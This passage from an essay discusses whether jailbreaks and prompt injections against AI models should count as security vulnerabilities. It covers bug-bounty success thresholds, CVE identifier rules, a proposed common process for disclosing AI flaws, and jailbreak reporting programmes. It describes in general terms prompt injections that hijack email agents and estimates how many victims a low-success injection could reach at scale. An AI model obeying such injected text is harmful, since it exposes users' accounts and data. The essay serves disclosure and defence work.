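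When Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, added language models to its rating taxonomy in version 1.12, it put jailbreaking under prompt injection instead of separating the two, and gave the whole category its top priority. A company that adopted those ratings unchanged would give a customer's role-play jailbreak the same priority as an attack that steals the contents of an email account.

Under OpenAI's rules, a prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time to qualify for a reward. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it's a poor measure of danger. An injection that works 10% of the time would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent emails (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52), and an attacker who sent it to 100,000 people could expect about 10,000 victims.

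OpenAI also says that it will generally not reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers, and won't assign them for misconfigurations. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak entirely on its servers and still published an identifier, so similar flaws at the two companies could have different public records. As the supplier, OpenAI has the right to decide first, but its decision isn't necessarily final. If a flaw is already public and OpenAI has announced in advance that it won't assign an identifier, rule 4.2.1.2 requires a Root, an organisation that supervises CNAs, to decide whether a vulnerability exists.

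### A common process for "flaws"

A researcher who finds a problem with a model may thus have to settle the question of whether it is a vulnerability before knowing where to send it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and co-authors propose a process that doesn't require this. They use the word "flaw" for a much wider class of problems than security vulnerabilities, including safety failures and other harmful behaviour, and want three changes:

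- Researchers would use a standard form for reports and follow agreed rules about how to test.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope, and would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and keep to the rules. Lawyers call this a safe harbour.
- Shared infrastructure would pass a report on to other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

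Legal protection matters because testing a safeguard often looks the same as attacking it and may break a developer's terms of use. A programme with selected members protects only those members. Anthropic's participants, for example, have permission to attack the test version they receive, but that permission does not cover an outsider who happens to find a jailbreak in the ordinary product. The proposal to share reports also makes sense because the same jailbreak technique often works on several companies' models.

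A channel that accepts every kind of flaw could be overwhelmed, because it will also receive every complaint about a wrong or annoying answer, and vulnerability programmes are already struggling to handle the reports they get. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants said that the number of reports they received had grown tenfold or more, which they attributed to AI tools for finding bugs. Many of these reports were duplicates or false alarms, and some were well written but didn't demonstrate any effect on security. A standard form might make reports easier to sort, but programmes would still need enough staff to review them.

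Still, the proposal's structure seems right to me. It would let a developer receive reports of Email and Wrong dose at the same address without calling them the same thing, and then send the mailbox flaw to security engineers and the dosing error to people who know about medicine.

### What the security label brings, and what it costs

Calling something a vulnerability brings it into an established system for reporting and repair. If the vulnerability is already public, the supplier has 72 hours to say whether it will assign an identifier before the decision passes to someone else. Suppliers have staff trained to reproduce reported problems, and companies have routines for acting on reports. *No CVE, No Problem*, published by Zafran, which sells security software, argues that the lack of such a system makes AI problems harder to deal with. If every researcher describes the same data-poisoning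 method differently, defenders find it harder to write detection rules or set deadlines for repair.

These benefits are real for Email but less certain for Jailbreak, where an identifier would have to name a technique without clear boundaries and a repair that is never quite complete. Developers can also commit to the deadlines without calling a jailbreak a vulnerability. Anthropic, for example, says it is creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and that it will start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class.

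One drawback is a diluted catalogue, which is NVIDIA's main worry. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast by the researcher Jerry Gamblin of 70,135 new CVE entries in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. If a single developer received 200 distinct working prompts a day and each got an identifier, that would add 73,000 entries in a year, though the rule about uncertain cases would prevent such an extreme result. Gamblin is relaxed about growth. He told the July forum that CVE is a naming system and that only a small fraction of entries ever need urgent action. But a name is only useful if people can recognise what it refers to when they meet it again, which is difficult with jailbreaks.

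Calling a jailbreak a vulnerability can also encourage secrecy, though it can equally encourage disclosure. Conventional practice is to keep a flaw quiet until there is a fix and then publish it, so that users know to install the fix. Under the CVE Program's rules, an identifier must be rejected if its vulnerability never becomes public. The August 2026 version of the rules also requires CNAs to offer a way of requesting identifiers without restrictive terms, or lose their right to decide first. In contrast, participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. There is a reasonable case for this, since publishing a jailbreak may help attackers find variants that the repair missed, and customers have nothing to install. But it also means that outsiders can't check how many jailbreaks there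 were, how serious they were, or how well the repairs worked.

The label may also draw attention away from harms that involve no attacker. OpenAI reasonably excludes hallucinations from its CVE policy, but the categories in its safety programme mostly cover abuse, hijacked agents and leaks of proprietary information. For other flaws that harm users, OpenAI will consider a reward case by case if there is a direct path to harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The wrong-dose case meets the first condition but probably not the second, because no single change would make a model reliable about medicines, although it would help if the software looked up doses in a reference work before the model answered. The parent can still report the error through the ordinary feedback button, which is also used for complaints about tone and spelling.
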